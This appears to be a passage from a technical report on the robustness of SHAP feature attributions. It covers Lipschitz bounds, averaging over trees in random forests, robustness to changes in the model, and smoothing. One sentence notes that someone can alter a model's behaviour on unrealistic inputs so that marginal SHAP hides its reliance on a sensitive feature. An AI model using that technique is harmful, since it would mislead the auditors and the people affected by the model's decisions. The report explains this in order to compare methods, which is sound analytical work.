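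Pala and García-Cuesta (2024), in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, point out this problem and propose averaging the ratio over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum. SHAP values for a tree are constant as long as no feature crosses any split point in the tree. The paper says they are constant for all inputs that follow the same branch, which is not quite right because replacing absent features can send an input down other branches, where its remaining features meet different split points.

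They moved each input by up to 1% of each feature's range, generated 10,000 neighbours, and kept those with the same predicted class. A lower average ratio means more robust explanations:

| | Wine | Glass | Seeds | Banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.00 | 1.89 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 1.75 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Random forest, agreeing trees only | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 1.28 |

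The last row is AXOM, the paper's own method, which averages the explanations of only the trees that vote for the forest's predicted class. It improved on the ordinary forest explanations by 15% to 27%, but it did so by explaining a different model from the one that made the prediction. By additivity, averaging over all the trees gives the forest's Shapley values, whereas AXOM leaves out 2.5% to 25% of the trees, depending on the dataset.

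The decision tree's perfect score on the wine data is also a weak reason to prefer it. The tree was simple, so none of the neighbours crossed a split that mattered. It got 88.9% of test predictions correct, compared with 100% for the forest.

### How far exact attributions can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how much exact attributions can change. They assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves. If absent features take their values from a single reference row or by the marginal rule, then

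$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Every coalition value is an average of model outputs, so it also changes by at most $L$ times the distance. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it changes by at most twice that. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the same bound applies. Combining $d$ such changes into a Euclidean distance gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

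The bound is usually far too high. In the running example, with all features between 0 and 1, $L$ is 35.4 and the bound on the ratio is 123, but the largest ratio that occurs is 22. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because the bounds depend on the model's steepest slope anywhere, not its slope near the input.

Under the conditional rule, a change in the known features also changes which values are plausible for the absent ones, so $L$ in the bound becomes $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the absent features can change. For two normally distributed features with standard deviations of 1, the formula for $M$ gives 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. $B$ is 1 for a model that outputs probabilities, so the extra term $2BM$ is about 1.2, 3.1 and 10 at these correlations, and zero if the features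 are independent.

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on a logistic regression with four features, two of them identical. For the marginal and single-row rules, the observed changes stayed below the bound and grew in proportion to the model's coefficients. The conditional rule produced larger changes, as expected from the theory, but its bound was infinite here and therefore uninformative.

They also trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a network smoother. More weight decay made the attributions more robust. The best evidence comes from a wine quality dataset with 11 features, where they evaluated all 2,048 coalitions and so had no coalition-sampling error. The networks' accuracy hardly changed. For images of handwritten digits, they estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random coalitions. A smoother network may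 also leave smaller residuals in the regression, which would reduce sampling error. Part of the improvement on the digits may therefore have come from more precise estimates.

These bounds do not cover the error of an estimator that draws new coalitions for each input. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to models that are smooth for most, rather than all, pairs of nearby inputs, but it has the same limitation because it also uses the theoretical definition of SHAP.

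### Small changes in the model

For two models $f$ and $f'$ and the same input, Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound:

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max|f-f'|$$

If compressing a model never changes its outputs by more than 0.01, no exact attribution can change by more than 0.02. The bound is less useful for retrained models, whose outputs can differ much more from the original's.

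The marginal and conditional rules differ in where the two models have to agree. The maximum covers every possible input under the marginal rule, including combinations of features that never occur, but only realistic inputs under the conditional rule. The two credit models from the section on background data agree on every real applicant but disagree completely about someone with a high income and low taxes, so only their marginal attributions differ.

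Lin and colleagues reproduced this pattern with two logistic regressions that relied on different copies of the same feature. The conditional attributions were almost the same for both models, but the marginal ones could differ greatly. Someone can exploit the same gap to deceive by altering a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so that SHAP no longer reveals its reliance on a sensitive feature while its predictions on real data stay the same. Conditional attributions are therefore more robust than marginal ones to changes in the model, though less robust to changes in the input.

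An explanation should also change when the model changes a lot. To test this, Lin and colleagues replaced the trained weights of their networks with random ones, one layer at a time. Once every layer was random, the Shapley attributions had almost no correlation with the original ones. For the wine network, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, still had a correlation of about 0.5 with its original attributions. Lin and colleagues also explained the original network twice to measure how much of the change came from sampling, a kind of control that the early robustness tests lacked.

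### When the explanation should change

As the first section explained, a method that smooths over a real jump in the model's output is more robust but less accurate. *ExSum* (2022) describes a case where the reasons for the decision also change. A decision tree first checks whether feature 2 is above 3, then uses different features on each side of that threshold. The reasons for its decisions may therefore be entirely different for two nearly identical inputs whose values of feature 2 are 2.99 and 3.01.

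Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were mainly concerned with changes that barely affect the prediction. Even then, the explanation should change if the features' individual contributions do. For example, with a background row of zeros, the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ predicts 2 for both (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), but the exact attributions are (1, 1) for the first input and (1.5, 0.5) for the second.

This also limits an alternative from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, such as its output or its internal representation of the input. (The paper uses "stability" for what this report calls robustness.) The comparison makes sense for the decision tree, where the explanation and the output may jump together. But in the additive model, the output doesn't change, so comparing with the output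 would make a correct explanation look extremely fragile.

How robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. They think an explanation may have to be more robust than the model itself for someone using the model to learn about the world, because that person needs the influences that hold across nearby inputs.

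One way to smooth attributions is to average them over neighbouring inputs. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) calls this Smoothed SHAP and finds, as expected, that a wider neighbourhood gives smoother attributions that reflect the model less well at the input itself. For an applicant just below the tree's threshold, Smoothed SHAP would mix the reasons for the decision about her with reasons that apply to people just above the threshold. This could help a researcher studying applicants near the threshold, but it would give the applicant reasons that played no part in her decision.
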